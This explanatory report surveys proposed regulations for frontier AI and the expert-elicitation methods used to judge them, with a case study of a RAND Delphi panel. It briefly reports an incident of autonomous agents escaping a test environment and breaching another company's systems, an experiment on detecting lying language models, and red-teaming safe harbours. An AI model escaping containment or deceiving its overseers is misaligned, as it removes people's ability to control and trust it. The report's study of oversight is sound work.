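# Proposed regulatory instruments for advanced AI and how experts judge their feasibility and effectiveness

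## The proposed instruments and the criteria for judging them

General-purpose AI models can perform a wide range of tasks, from answering medical questions to writing and running software. A few companies, called developers, train the most capable ones, known as frontier models. Proposals to regulate these models respond to several risks: people may use a model for cyberattacks, a model may act against the intentions of the people running it, and someone may steal the model.

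Regulation of advanced AI has only begun. The European Union adopted its AI Act in 2024. In the United States, California's law on frontier models took effect on January 1, 2026, and similar laws in New York and Illinois take effect a year later, according to DLA Piper's *The Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026), a law firm's guide to the Illinois statute. Far more measures have been proposed. *Advanced AI governance*, a literature review with more than 700 notes, collects options for legislatures, courts, companies, chipmakers and international bodies. The table sorts the main proposals into eight groups. Each entry is an instrument (a specific legal or policy measure) or a family of instruments.

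| Instrument | What it requires | Of whom | Who would enforce it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosure and incident reporting | Publish a safety framework and reports on new models; notify the state of serious incidents | Developers of frontier models | An attorney general or a regulator |
| Third-party audits | Give an independent assessor access to systems and records; publish the findings | Developers; in some laws auditors must also register | An attorney general or a regulator, with an agency to register auditors |
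| Safety standards | Follow a written procedure for testing models and managing risk | Developers, and companies that use their models | Nobody, while a standard is voluntary; a regulator, once a law makes it binding |
| Thresholds | Nothing alone: a preset level of compute, capability or risk decides who bears extra duties | Developers whose models cross the level | Whoever enforces the attached duty |
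| Licensing | Obtain permission before training or releasing a model | Developers of models above a threshold | A national authority that can refuse or withdraw permission |
| Liability and insurance | Pay for harm that a model causes; carry cover against such claims | Developers, and sometimes companies that deploy models | Courts; insurers, through premiums and conditions |
| Controls on chips and computing power | Account for advanced chips, check customers, restrict exports or build limits into the hardware | Chipmakers, cloud companies and exporters | Export-control and other national authorities |
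| International agencies and treaties | Keep AI development within agreed limits and accept inspection | States, and through them developers | An international agency that inspects; member states that impose sanctions |

In practice the rows overlap, and most involve thresholds. These are usually set by training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) gives two examples: 10^25 operations in the EU's AI Act and 10^26 in an executive order by President Biden. Illinois also uses 10^26, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini. The California report calls all such thresholds imperfect, because most risks rise continuously while a threshold sharply divides developers into those it covers and those it doesn't.

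Proposals for compute thresholds vary in where they set the threshold, and even more in what happens above it, which may be paperwork or a prohibition. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares eight proposals for international agreements on AI. Only four of them name compute limits, and the level above which those four would forbid training ranges from 10^24 to 10^27 operations, a thousandfold difference. Experts who favour a compute threshold may therefore have very different laws in mind.

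Licensing schemes often include elements from the other rows. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes that only developers who submit to oversight may train potentially dangerous models, and that access to the newest chips should depend on taking part. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, reported that US Senate negotiators have drafted a bill that combines a duty of care for AI companies with a federal power to block unsafe models. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) prefers insurance to other market-based schemes, arguing that it is a mature industry which governments already know how to regulate.

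Chips attract attention because regulators can detect computing power, count it and deny access to it, which they cannot easily do with a model's abilities or training data. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) gives this rationale, then criticises the policies that rely on it because they assume, without showing, that hardware controls will work.

### Five criteria

That criticism concerns only one of the ways in which an instrument can fail. Five criteria keep them apart.

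Effectiveness is how much an instrument would reduce a stated risk if it were in force and carried out, so a treaty that no state will sign can still score highly. Technical feasibility is whether the methods an instrument needs exist and work. Political feasibility is whether a given government or group of states is likely to adopt the instrument in a given period, so a score means little without a named government or group and a period. Enforceability is whether the authorities can detect and punish breaches. Desirability is whether experts would want the instrument adopted after considering all its effects, including drawbacks unrelated to the risk.

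An expert who calls an instrument "unfeasible" may mean that the method it requires does not exist, that the legislature will not vote for it, or that companies would evade it.

### The third-party audit under each criterion

A third-party audit is a safety assessment of a model or company by someone independent of the developer. It is an example of how much the five verdicts on a single instrument can differ.

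The argument that third-party audits would be effective relies on comparisons with other industries. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) argue in *Frontier AI Auditing* that public disclosure cannot settle whether a developer is safe, since many of the relevant details are legitimately confidential and take expertise to interpret, and that self-assessment has a poor record in other industries. Several of them work for organisations that assess AI systems, including METR and Apollo Research. The Transparency Coalition, a campaign group, makes the comparison with accountancy in *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*, citing Arthur Andersen, the firm that approved Enron's accounts and collapsed when the fraud came out. The example is also evidence against relying on auditors' concern for their reputations, since that concern did not make Arthur Andersen catch the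 fraud in time.

The value of an audit also depends on what the auditor checks. In Illinois, the auditor will report on whether a developer complies with the part of the law on safety frameworks, but the developer writes its own framework, so a company could pass by faithfully following a weak one. Brundage and colleagues also warn that an accurate conclusion may become misleading within days or weeks, as the developer changes the model or the software around it. They give reasons to think audits would reduce risk, but they do not measure by how much.

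Whether an audit is technically feasible depends on its depth. Brundage and colleagues describe four levels of assurance. At the lowest, which matches the best current practice, the auditor relies heavily on what the company provides. At the highest, the auditor could rule out significant deception by the company. They regard the second-lowest level as a near-term goal for the leading developers and the top two as not yet feasible, technically or organisationally.

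Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, tested part of this experimentally. They trained small neural networks to act as auditors, and varied how far each could see into a model's internal layers, how many queries it could make and how large it was. When the task was to estimate how differently a model treats two groups of people, extra queries and a larger auditor helped more than deeper access. When the task was to catch a developer who had swapped a model's real response for its response to something else, access was decisive. When the task was to detect lies by four large language models, access to a first internal layer was crucial, and more data and computing power helped modestly. Deeper access sometimes did not help with kinds of lie that the auditor had not met in training. The first two tasks used small models built for the experiment,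 which are very different from a frontier developer's systems, but the results suggest that how much access auditors need depends on the task.

Restrictive terms of access can make an investigation fail even when suitable methods exist. Goyal and colleagues describe the only external investigation of an incident in which autonomous OpenAI agents escaped a testing environment and breached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Three researchers carried it out over six days in OpenAI's offices. They had seven questions agreed in advance and could not query the main model involved, and OpenAI could redact non-public information from their report.

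Audit requirements look politically feasible in some states but doubtful in Congress. Illinois enacted the first American audit mandate in July 2026. Two months later California passed two laws on auditors, which provide for a state registry by January 2029 and bar unregistered auditors from that date. Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026) reports that OpenAI supported both laws and the Business Software Alliance, a trade association, opposed them. OpenAI had also endorsed the Illinois bill, according to Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) reports that two House members introduced the FRONTIER Act in July, which includes uniform national rules on audits. By mid-September eleven AI bills had cleared committee,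 including one that would require outside audits, but Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026) found that none had reached the House floor.

The Illinois audit mandate is less enforceable than it sounds. The state attorney general can easily discover that a developer has hired no auditor, but a bad audit or a bad finding is harder to detect. Before the report goes to the state, the developer decides what to redact on the permitted grounds of trade secrets, security and legal compliance. DLA Piper found no provision that gives any state body an explicit right to the unredacted text, although the developer must keep a copy for as long as it deploys a frontier model and for five years afterward. The penalties are also small relative to revenue. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois joins growing state level effort to regulate frontier AI* puts them at up to $1 million for a first violation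 and $3 million for later ones. Because the audit duty covers only companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue, a first fine would cost even the smallest of them less than 0.2 percent of a year's revenue.

Desirability covers all the remaining considerations. Audits might let insurers, investors and customers rely on AI with more confidence, which Brundage and colleagues count as a major benefit. But the access auditors need can leak information. Goyal and colleagues point out that even ordinary outside access to a model allows people to extract training data or copy some of its abilities. The Business Software Alliance objected that California was building its own audit regime while national and international standards were still developing. Demand for audits may also exceed the supply of competent auditors, which could reduce audits to box-ticking. Experts who agree on all these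 facts could still disagree about whether an audit is desirable, because some care more about trade secrets and others about undetected failures.

### Why policymakers turn to experts

Outcome data would be better evidence than expert opinion, but hardly any exist. The first compulsory audits in Illinois start in 2028, and the oldest of the three state laws has been in force for less than a year. Licensing of frontier models and a treaty to limit their training are still proposals.

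Waiting alone will not show whether an instrument prevents the worst harms, because those harms are rare. Suppose a catastrophe has a 2 percent chance of happening in any given year, and an instrument halves that chance. The chance of ten years without the catastrophe is then about 82 percent without the instrument and 90 percent with it. A regulator would learn almost nothing about whether the instrument had worked from a decade without the catastrophe. Smaller incidents are more common and can provide some evidence, which is one argument for making developers report them. In Illinois, developers will have 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, or 24 if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, according to the Illinois Senate GOP's *New law establishes AI safety and transparency standards* (2026).

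Waiting to regulate also has drawbacks. The Collingridge dilemma, named after the technology scholar David Collingridge, is that a technology's effects are hard to foresee early on, but by the time they are plain, the technology is hard to change. In *Governing rapid technological change*, Ojanen, Anttila and colleagues (2025) consider AI perhaps the clearest case of this dilemma. They add the pacing problem, which is that laws take years to enact and change in small steps while technology moves faster.

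*Advanced AI governance* includes two cases among its examples of past failures of technology governance. In the mid-2000s, campaigners tried to put "killer robots" on the disarmament agenda and failed because others thought the subject too speculative. During the Cold War, the United States restricted exports of high-performance computers but struggled to update the rules as fast as the hardware improved.

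One response is to write rules that demand less foresight. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, defends compulsory transparency as the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than prescriptive rules can. Ojanen and colleagues describe another response, common in EU law, of regulating uses and effects without naming particular technologies. Both still depend on predictions about what will work. Expert elicitation, a structured procedure for collecting and combining expert judgements, makes those predictions explicit. Its best-known form is the Delphi survey, in which experts usually answer anonymously over several rounds. The results of expert elicitation are forecasts and opinions, limited by what the experts know.

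### Where the lists of options come from

To give experts a set of instruments to judge, researchers usually assemble a list from earlier reports, laws and standards, then merge duplicates and sort the rest. Saeri, Lloyd George and colleagues (2025), a team based at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), did this on a large scale in *Mapping AI Risk Mitigations*. They chose 13 widely discussed documents from 2023 to 2025 and extracted 831 mitigations, meaning actions that reduce the likelihood or impact of a risk. They grouped the mitigations from four documents, tested the grouping on further documents and revised it three times. The final version has four categories and 23 subcategories, and only 16 mitigations did not fit any category. The team also tried language models, but their output omitted some mitigations and included others that were not in the documents, so people did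 the extraction instead.

Testing and auditing was the largest subcategory, with 127 entries, just ahead of risk management with 125. Model alignment, the effort to make systems follow human values and intentions, had nine. Saeri and colleagues caution that frequency does not necessarily reflect importance. In their data, two long documents, one from the US standards institute NIST and one from the British government, supplied 373 of the 831 entries, or 45 percent. A measure can therefore have a high count because one document split it into many parts.

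Two of the 13 documents are themselves surveys of experts, so options that earlier researchers chose to ask about can reappear as recommendations in the literature. The team also found that different documents use "red teaming", which broadly means attacking a system to find its faults, for different actions by different people.

The scan's coverage is uneven in a way that matters for regulation. The team selected documents by judgement, without a systematic search, and included only those in English, most of them from the US, the EU or the UK. These documents focus on what developers can do inside their own organisations. None of the 23 subcategories is named after licensing, liability, insurance or treaties, which make up a good part of the political debate. The team did not rate any of the 831 entries for effectiveness or cost.

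## How expert judgement is collected and scored

The organisers of an expert elicitation choose which instruments to include, word the questions, recruit a panel and collect its ratings. Most methods then show panel members how their answers compare with everyone else's and let them revise. Finally, the organisers reduce the answers to a score. A choice at any of these steps can change the verdict on an instrument, even if the experts' opinions stay the same.

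### Five kinds of elicitation

In a one-off agreement survey, organisers send out a list of statements once, and respondents mark how far they agree with each. This takes little time, so it can reach a large group, and it works well for finding out what experts want. But respondents never see each other's reasons or revise their answers, so a misreading or an overlooked objection stays in the data. Agreement with a statement of the form "developers should do X" also shows only that experts consider X desirable, not that they expect it to be effective.

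Researchers at RAND, an American research organisation, developed the Delphi method in the late 1940s and early 1950s. *RAND Methodological Guidance for Conducting and Critically Appraising Delphi Panels* (Khodyakov, Grant and colleagues, 2023) describes the classic form, which often opens with a round in which panel members suggest issues. They then answer closed questions anonymously and give reasons, see a summary of the group's answers beside their own, and answer again. Anonymity limits the influence of dominant members and lets people change their minds without embarrassment. The classic Delphi suits questions that have an answer nobody knows yet, such as when a technology will arrive. It goes wrong when organisers push too hard for agreement. According to Khodyakov and colleagues, two or three rounds are usually enough, and further rounds lead members to drop out or dissenters to give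 in just to finish.

In a Policy Delphi, organisers deliberately recruit people with opposed views and ask them to rate each option separately on criteria such as desirability and feasibility. Panellists can also propose new options or better wording. The method brings out arguments that a search for consensus would hide. The percentage of the panel that supports a position is easy to misuse, because it partly reflects whom the organisers invited.

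In a Real-Time Delphi, members log in when they like, see the group's current answers and revise their own as often as they want, instead of answering in rounds. Khodyakov and colleagues report that its results resemble those of conventional Delphis and that it may reduce the burden on members and the number who leave. Its weakness is uneven feedback. The first people to answer see a simulated group response or none at all, while later ones see whatever answers have accumulated, so an unrepresentative early group could sway later answers.

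Forecasting panels give numerical predictions, often probabilities, which organisers can later check against events. The Forecasting Research Institute runs one such panel, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), whose topics have included regulation. Forecasters can state how unsure they are, so analysts can separate each expert's own uncertainty from disagreement between experts. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) found in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* that uncertainty and disagreement each made up roughly half of the total variation in LEAP's expert forecasts.

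Checks on accuracy give no reason to treat experts as especially good forecasters. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 169 people, some specialists and some "superforecasters" with proven records. *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found that the two groups were about equally accurate on 38 questions that had resolved by mid-2025. On AI, forecasters have tended to underestimate short-term progress. The institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that models' benchmark scores exceeded most forecasters' near-term expectations.

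Forecasting panels are less suited to judging effectiveness. Researchers can score a forecast of whether Congress will pass a licensing law by 2030, but not a forecast of how much risk the law will remove, because nobody will observe the same years without the law.

### ROMPER, a method for rating policies

*ROMPER* (Grant and Smart, 2024) sets out a procedure for rating policies that lack outcome data. The name stands for the RAND/USC OPTIC Method for Policy Expert Ratings. Grant and Smart developed the procedure for American state laws on opioids. RAND has also run a Delphi study on AI policy.

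The organisers first divide the policy area into broad domains and then into increasingly specific types. In the first study, this produced 15 laws on pharmacy access to naloxone, a drug that reverses opioid overdoses. Specific types make it possible to see whether experts think a detail matters. For AI, a licence for training above 10^24 operations and one that starts at 10^27 would be separate entries. Each added entry also means more ratings. With 15 laws and four outcomes, each member gives 60 ratings, then rates everything again. In the feedback from ROMPER's panels, 62 percent of participants agreed that taking part took a lot of effort.

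Two panels work side by side, and nobody sits on both. Members of the effectiveness panel rate what each policy would do to particular outcomes, on a scale from 1 to 9 where 5 means no effect. In the naloxone study they did so on the assumption that a state had implemented the law as intended, according to the *Proceedings of the Addiction Health Services Research (AHSR) 2020* (2020). Members of the implementation panel rate four other things on a nine-point scale from low to high:

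- acceptability to the general public
- feasibility, meaning whether a state or community could implement the policy as intended
- affordability for society
- equity in the policy's effects on health across the people concerned

Grant and Smart split the panels to reduce the burden on members. The split also makes a member's dislike of a policy's cost less likely to bias their estimate of its effect, but it means that no member weighs effect against cost. The four ratings also don't separately cover political feasibility or enforceability, which a legislator would want to know about an AI law.

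Grant and Smart recommend 20 to 40 members for each panel. They found candidates through publications, advisers and membership lists, and asked these candidates to nominate others. They approached researchers, policymakers, advocates, healthcare providers, social service workers and people with lived experience, and paid participants $300 for completing all the rounds.

In the first round, members rate the policies and explain their ratings. In the second round, they see a chart of everyone's ratings with their own marked, read a summary of the reasons, and discuss the results anonymously in a moderated online forum. In the third round, they rate all the policies again on their own. Each round takes about an hour to complete and stays open for one to three weeks.

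84 percent of participants agreed at least slightly that the discussion had influenced their final ratings, but this figure doesn't show whether they were persuaded by evidence or wanted to fit in. One participant complained that most of the others "extrapolated a lot from weak literature that supported their biases" and wanted a review of the research to discuss. For most proposals on frontier AI, there would be little research to review.

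### The test for disagreement

RAND's panels measure consensus but do not require it, as *SEaRCH™ expert panel process* notes. ROMPER uses a test from an older RAND method for judging medical treatments. Analysts find the 30th and 70th percentiles of the final ratings. The distance between them, called the inter-percentile range, covers the middle 40 percent of the panel. They then compare it with a limit, the inter-percentile range adjusted for symmetry:

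limit = 2.35 + 1.5 × the distance between the range's midpoint and 5

If the range exceeds the limit, the panel counts as being in disagreement. Otherwise, the analysts report the median as the panel's view. Four invented panels show how the test works.

| Invented panel | 30th percentile | 70th percentile | Range | Midpoint | Limit | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared uncertainty | 4.5 | 5.5 | 1 | 5 | 2.35 | No disagreement |
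| Split | 2 | 8 | 6 | 5 | 2.35 | Disagreement |
| Moderate spread around the middle | 3.5 | 6.5 | 3 | 5 | 2.35 | Disagreement |
| Moderate spread near the top | 6 | 9 | 3 | 7.5 | 6.1 | No disagreement |

Suppose the uncertain panel and the split panel both have a median of 5. Most members of the uncertain panel hold a view close to 5, but perhaps nobody in the split panel does, because its median falls between two camps. A minister who saw only the medians would think the panels had reached the same verdict and would miss the division in the split panel, which is the useful finding.

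The two panels with a moderate spread have equally wide ranges but get opposite results. *Quality Measures to Enhance the Management and Treatment of Primary Biliary Cholangitis* (2025), which uses the same test, explains that the more lopsided the ratings, the wider the range has to be to count as disagreement. This makes sense because people whose ratings run from 6 to 9 are on the same side of the scale and differ over how good a policy is, while ratings from 3.5 to 6.5 fall on both sides.

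The last term of the formula needs care when reused, because Grant and Smart print it as 5 minus the midpoint, which is negative whenever ratings are high. Applied as printed, the formula would give a result of disagreement for a panel whose members had all given a 9. *Development of a Metric to Detect and Decrease Low-Value Prescribing* (Radomski, Decker and colleagues, 2022) correctly defines the term as a distance, which is never negative.

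The test can miss strong disagreement. If 15 of 20 experts rate a policy 8 and the other five rate it 1, both percentiles are 8, the range is zero, and the analysts report agreement. The test also can't distinguish between different reasons for giving a 5. On ROMPER's effectiveness scale, 5 means "no effect", but an expert who has no idea may well choose it too. A "don't know" option would help to separate the two.

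### Percentage cut-offs and total scores

Many studies use a simpler rule and declare consensus once a set share of the panel gives similar answers. *Developing expert international consensus statements for opioid-sparing analgesia using the Delphi method* sets the share at 75 percent, which it calls a commonly accepted threshold. Ojanen and colleagues, in their Policy Delphi on European AI governance, counted agreement above 80 percent as high consensus, above 70 as medium and above 60 as low. Agreement of 78 percent would therefore meet the first study's threshold for consensus but count as only medium consensus in the second.

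A cut-off is easy to understand, and a strict one detects the five dissenters that the range test misses. But if consensus requires 75 percent of ratings to fall between 7 and 9, the report records "no consensus" for both the uncertain panel and the split panel. Readers learn only that neither panel endorsed the policy, not that the members of one were unsure while those of the other disagreed.

The level of consensus also depends heavily on which answers the analysts combine. Ojanen and colleagues used five-point scales and combined neighbouring answers. On one question, 41 percent of respondents chose the neutral answer and 41 percent chose "unlikely". The researchers recorded this as high consensus on "neutral to unlikely", although half of those respondents had not taken a side.

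In a small panel, one person can change the consensus label. On the European scale, agreement by 15 of 19 members (79 percent) counts as medium consensus, while agreement by 16 (84 percent) counts as high.

Some studies calculate a total instead. *Policy options to facilitate cancer genomic variant data sharing* counted "strongly disagree" as −2, "disagree" as −1, "agree" as +1 and "strongly agree" as +2. One option scored 20 for effectiveness because nine panelists strongly agreed that it was effective, seven agreed, three disagreed and one strongly disagreed. A panel split evenly between "strongly agree" and "strongly disagree" scores zero, as does one split evenly between "agree" and "disagree". The study then added the scores for effectiveness, feasibility and priority, so an effective measure that nobody could carry out can tie with an easy one that does little. This defeats the purpose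 of rating the criteria separately.

Organisers should choose the statistic before they see the answers, because the choice affects the result. *Consensus Methods* (Fink, Kosecoff and colleagues, 1991) gave guidelines on specifying acceptable levels of agreement. Grant and Smart publicly registered both of their studies in advance.

### Who answers and who leaves

Organisers choose whom to invite, and invitees choose whether to answer. Ojanen and colleagues wrote to 203 experts and got 22 responses (11 percent) in the first round, only two of them from industry. People who answer a questionnaire on AI regulation probably care about it more than those who ignore the invitation, and they may favour it more. Most participants in ROMPER's panels were researchers rather than people with direct experience of the policies, despite the effort to recruit widely. Khodyakov and colleagues warn that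 Delphi panels do not represent a larger population, and they note that critics fault the method because its results are hard to replicate and depend on who takes part. If 80 percent of a panel supports audits, that figure describes only the panel, and adding a margin of error would not make it an estimate for all experts.

Some studies give more weight to the answers of confident members, but research that Khodyakov and colleagues cite found the weighted results less accurate than the unweighted ones.

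Consensus can rise between rounds because members drop out, even if nobody changes their mind. Suppose that 15 of 20 experts (75 percent) support a measure. If two of the five opponents leave, support rises to 15 of 18 (83 percent), which moves the measure from medium to high consensus on the European scale.

The number of panel members who drop out between rounds varies widely. In the ROMPER results that Grant and Smart use as an illustration, the effectiveness panel shrank from 23 to 21 and the implementation panel from 21 to 19. *Participatory development of a target policy profile to support soil-transmitted helminth elimination* describes a health-policy Delphi that fell from 20 respondents to 10. Analysts can test whether dropout affected the verdicts by filling the gaps with the departed members' first-round ratings.

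The European study had 19 respondents in its second round, only 12 of whom had answered the first. Ojanen and colleagues added new respondents to widen the range of views and gave the panel only general findings from the first round. The second round was therefore closer to a new survey than to a revision of earlier answers, and differences between the rounds cannot show that experts changed their minds.

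### Leading questions and the LEAP correction

A survey question can be leading or combine two issues. Ojanen and colleagues asked whether EU policy should keep relying on "industry self-regulation" through standards, conformity assessments and codes of practice. An expert who likes strict standards but distrusts self-regulation cannot answer this accurately, and the term "industry self-regulation" encourages experts to disagree.

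The format of a question can greatly change the answers. Yarrow Bouchard (2025), in *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey*, cites an earlier survey by the institute about human extinction by 2100. The median was 5 percent when respondents had to answer in percent, and one in 15 million when they had to give odds of one in some number, with examples of rare events such as lightning strikes to guide them. One of LEAP's researchers replied that this problem is specific to very low probabilities and is not evidence about question phrasing in general.

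Bouchard mainly criticised a LEAP question about three scenarios for AI in 2030, labelled slow, moderate and rapid progress. Even the slow scenario included household robots that can load a dishwasher, and Bouchard argued that making the lowest option so advanced could anchor answers upward. The LEAP researcher replied that respondents only had to choose the closest scenario, so "slow" also covered anything slower. The researcher added that some panelists thought the slow scenario had already come true.

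A different flaw led to a correction in LEAP's report, which originally stated that the average expert saw a 23 percent chance of the rapid scenario. But the question had asked what percentage of LEAP panelists would pick each scenario as the best match at the end of 2030. Bouchard raised the problem, and the blogger titotal explained it in detail in *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*.

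An example adapted from titotal's shows how far the best-scoring answer can be from an expert's belief. Suppose an expert believes that rapid progress has a 23 percent chance, and expects 90 percent of the panel to choose "rapid" if it happens and 20 percent if it doesn't. Under the scoring rule LEAP used, which penalises the square of the error, the best answer is the average of those two percentages weighted by their chances, which is 0.23 × 90 + 0.77 × 20, or about 36 percent. Under a rule that penalises the absolute error, the best answer is 20 percent.

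The institute asked the question indirectly so that the forecasts could be scored. In 2030 people may still dispute which scenario came true, but anyone will be able to count the panel's votes. *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* recommends a related technique, reciprocal scoring, in which top forecasters predict one another's judgements. The institute pointed out that none of the report's five main findings depended on this question, and titotal agreed that the error did not invalidate the rest of the report.

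After the criticism, the institute revised the report to say that the average expert expects 23 percent of LEAP panelists to choose the rapid scenario. The new wording describes the question accurately, but the answers are still unreliable. At least one respondent admitted to misreading the question, and nobody knows how many others gave their own probability of rapid progress instead of a prediction about the panel. titotal suggests first asking experts how likely each scenario is, and then asking what they think the panel will say.

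## Eleven legal and policy options for the United States: the RAND Delphi

*Legal and Policy Approaches to Mitigate Catastrophic Harms from AI* (Romanosky, Treyger and Alhajjar, 2026) reports a RAND Delphi study in which 24 US-based experts in AI technology and policy assessed 11 categories of legal and policy measures for the United States. The study concerned catastrophic harms, such as cyberattacks, the use of AI to make biological weapons, and loss of human control over AI systems. The panel answered online in three rounds in January and February 2025, and RAND published the study in March 2026.

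The experts considered whether each category would give people an incentive to make such a catastrophe less likely. They judged most of the 11 categories to be of uncertain desirability and feasibility. Voluntary safety standards and incentives to find and disclose risks did better than the rest. The experts saw the least promise in stricter measures, including mandatory audits, mandatory safety standards and government restrictions on particular actors. They also thought the federal government was unlikely to adopt comprehensive measures within five to ten years.

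The panel's two favourites can go ahead without a new law, while every option RAND names at the bottom depends on government compulsion. Standards show this contrast best because the same standard can be voluntary or mandatory. Technical doubts can hardly explain why the panel put the voluntary version near the top and the mandatory one near the bottom, since if nobody knows how to test a model for a dangerous ability, a standard that calls for the test is equally useless in either form. More likely, the experts did not expect a government to adopt or enforce the mandatory version, or they disliked the side effects of compulsion.

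A low rank here is therefore weak evidence that a measure would fail if enacted. An expert who believes that compulsory audits would greatly reduce risk but that Congress will never require them could reasonably call them unpromising. Experts in another survey, which asked about technical feasibility, rated audits highly.

By the end of the study, the panel had grown more sceptical about the feasibility of most categories. This can happen in a Delphi because members read one another's objections and find them convincing. The experts may also have lost faith in Washington between rounds because of outside events. According to a paper from the Hoover Institution, the Trump administration rescinded President Biden's executive order on AI in January 2025 and adopted a "light touch" policy.

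Some of the optimists may also have left the panel. A summary on ThinkTankWeekly (2026), a website that condenses think-tank publications, lists 16 experts, not 24. If 16 is the number who finished, a third of the panel dropped out, which could explain some of the shift.

The same summary gives measures aimed at AI developers an average effectiveness score of 3.3, compared with 3.0 for those aimed at users without malicious intent and 2.3 for those aimed at malicious users. These figures may be unreliable, because ThinkTankWeekly also reports that the experts rated nearly all the categories as desirable, whereas RAND reports uncertainty. The order is still plausible, because developers have money and a reputation to lose, while someone planning a biological attack has already decided to break far more serious laws.

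### Safe harbours and disclosure programmes

To strengthen risk disclosure in the near term, RAND proposes suitably structured disclosure programmes and legal safe harbours for researchers.

A safe harbour protects people who meet certain conditions from penalties they might otherwise face. AI researchers may need one because testing a model for dangerous behaviour often means breaking the developer's rules. Someone who tries to make a chatbot explain how to build a weapon violates the usage policy, even if they plan to report the flaw. The company can close their account or threaten to sue.

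*A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre et al., 2024) proposes that developers voluntarily make two commitments. The first, a legal safe harbour, is not to take legal action over good-faith research in the public interest, provided the researcher follows established practice for disclosing security vulnerabilities. The second, a technical safe harbour, is not to close the researcher's account for such work. Both would cover research into any kind of flaw, including any output that usage policies forbid.

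The technical commitment matters because a company can close an account very easily, whereas a lawsuit costs money and attracts attention. It is also easier to abuse than the legal one, since a person who wants instructions for a weapon can pose as a researcher. If the developer alone judges good faith, researchers who embarrass it are poorly protected. A company's promise not to sue does not bind prosecutors, so full legal protection would take a statute, which is harder to obtain than the promise.

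A disclosure programme sets out what happens after a researcher finds a flaw. In coordinated disclosure, a long-standing practice in software security, the researcher reports the flaw privately and gives the developer time to fix it before publishing. A bug bounty adds a payment for each valid report. The timetable is harder to set for AI because fixing a model may require further training, whereas a small patch can often fix ordinary software. The same attack may also work on competitors' models, whose developers need warning before anyone publishes.

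The Federation of American Scientists (FAS), a policy organisation, wants Congress to create bounties for research on AI safety. It argues that small safety teams inside companies cannot evaluate all the risks from general-purpose technology, and that companies often fail to reward work that could expose flaws in their own systems. But the proposal depends on Congress, and the RAND panel expected little from Congress. A company could start its own bounty without legislation, but it would then decide what counts as a flaw and how much to pay.

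Even a generous programme of this kind covers only what outsiders can test, which is mostly the released product. Outside researchers cannot examine a model that a company uses only internally, or check how well the company guards its models against theft. Audits are meant to cover both, so disclosure incentives can only partly replace audits.

### Voluntary standards and their compulsory versions

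Voluntary standards are easy to adopt because no legislature has to pass them and companies can decline the parts they dislike. They can still have legal consequences. When American courts decide whether a company was negligent, they ask what precautions were reasonable, which may be more than the industry usually takes. A victim's lawyer could therefore cite a published framework, such as NIST's on AI risk management, as evidence of what a careful developer would have done. A court need not accept that argument, but a developer that ignores a well-known standard takes a legal risk.

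That may be too little pressure. MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, a June 2026 Delphi study of 272 experts, lists among its implications that voluntary action by developers needs rules and enforcement. Its experts judged that 18 of 24 risks had more than a 10 percent chance of causing catastrophic outcomes on current trajectories. The RAND panel, by contrast, doubted that the federal government would adopt comprehensive measures soon and was unsure whether most of the categories were desirable.

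The US National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) also acknowledges two practical objections to mandatory evaluations in *Required Evaluations*: there are few standards to evaluate a system against, and the costs weigh most on smaller businesses. The shortage of standards is a reason to develop voluntary ones first, so that auditors later have something to check systems against. On this view, the panel's ranking seems more like an order for introducing the policies than a rejection of audits. The cost objection applies less to laws that exempt small companies, as the Illinois audit mandate does.

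In *AI Regulation*, Ho and colleagues assess disclosure, registration, licensing and auditing, and urge caution about all four on technical and institutional grounds. They argue that computer scientists propose solutions that may be infeasible or illegal, while lawyers propose rules that may be technically impossible. Their caution about disclosure usefully qualifies the RAND ranking, because a measure that is easy to adopt can still be badly designed.

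### How liability is meant to work

Liability and compulsory insurance can make carelessness expensive without a regulator approving each model, so they could help address the main weakness of voluntary measures. Neither was one of the RAND panel's two favourites.

Tort law lets people who are harmed seek compensation in court from whoever is responsible. As an article in Lawfare (2024) explains, the prospect of damages or a costly settlement is meant to give AI developers a reason to adopt safer practices before anyone is hurt. In an earlier RAND report, *U.S. Tort Liability for Large-Scale Artificial Intelligence Damages*, Ramakrishnan, Smith and Downey (2024) found that careless developers already face considerable liability and that taking due care reduces it.

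Under negligence, a person harmed by an AI model must show that the developer failed to take reasonable care and that this failure caused the harm. That is difficult when the evidence is in the company's files and few judges know what a reasonable safety test looks like. Under strict liability, the victim must still show that the model caused the harm, but not that the developer was careless. Noema's *Your AI Breaks It?* argues for treating frontier AI like blasting with dynamite or keeping wild animals, activities for which American courts already impose strict liability.

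Strict liability also gives developers a reason to take precautions that a court would never think to demand. A developer liable only for negligence can stop once it has done what a judge would consider reasonable. If it must pay for every accident, it gains from any precaution that costs less than the harm prevented, including those only it knows about.

Both rules stop working properly when the harm exceeds what the developer can pay. Suppose a developer has $50 billion in assets, its model has a 1 percent annual chance of causing a disaster for which the developer would be liable, and a safety programme would halve that chance. The table compares two sizes of disaster.

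| | Disaster costing $40 billion | Disaster costing $1 trillion |
|---|---|---|
| Expected harm the programme prevents each year | $200 million | $5 billion |
| Most the developer could pay after a disaster | $40 billion | $50 billion |
| Expected payments the developer avoids each year | $200 million | $250 million |

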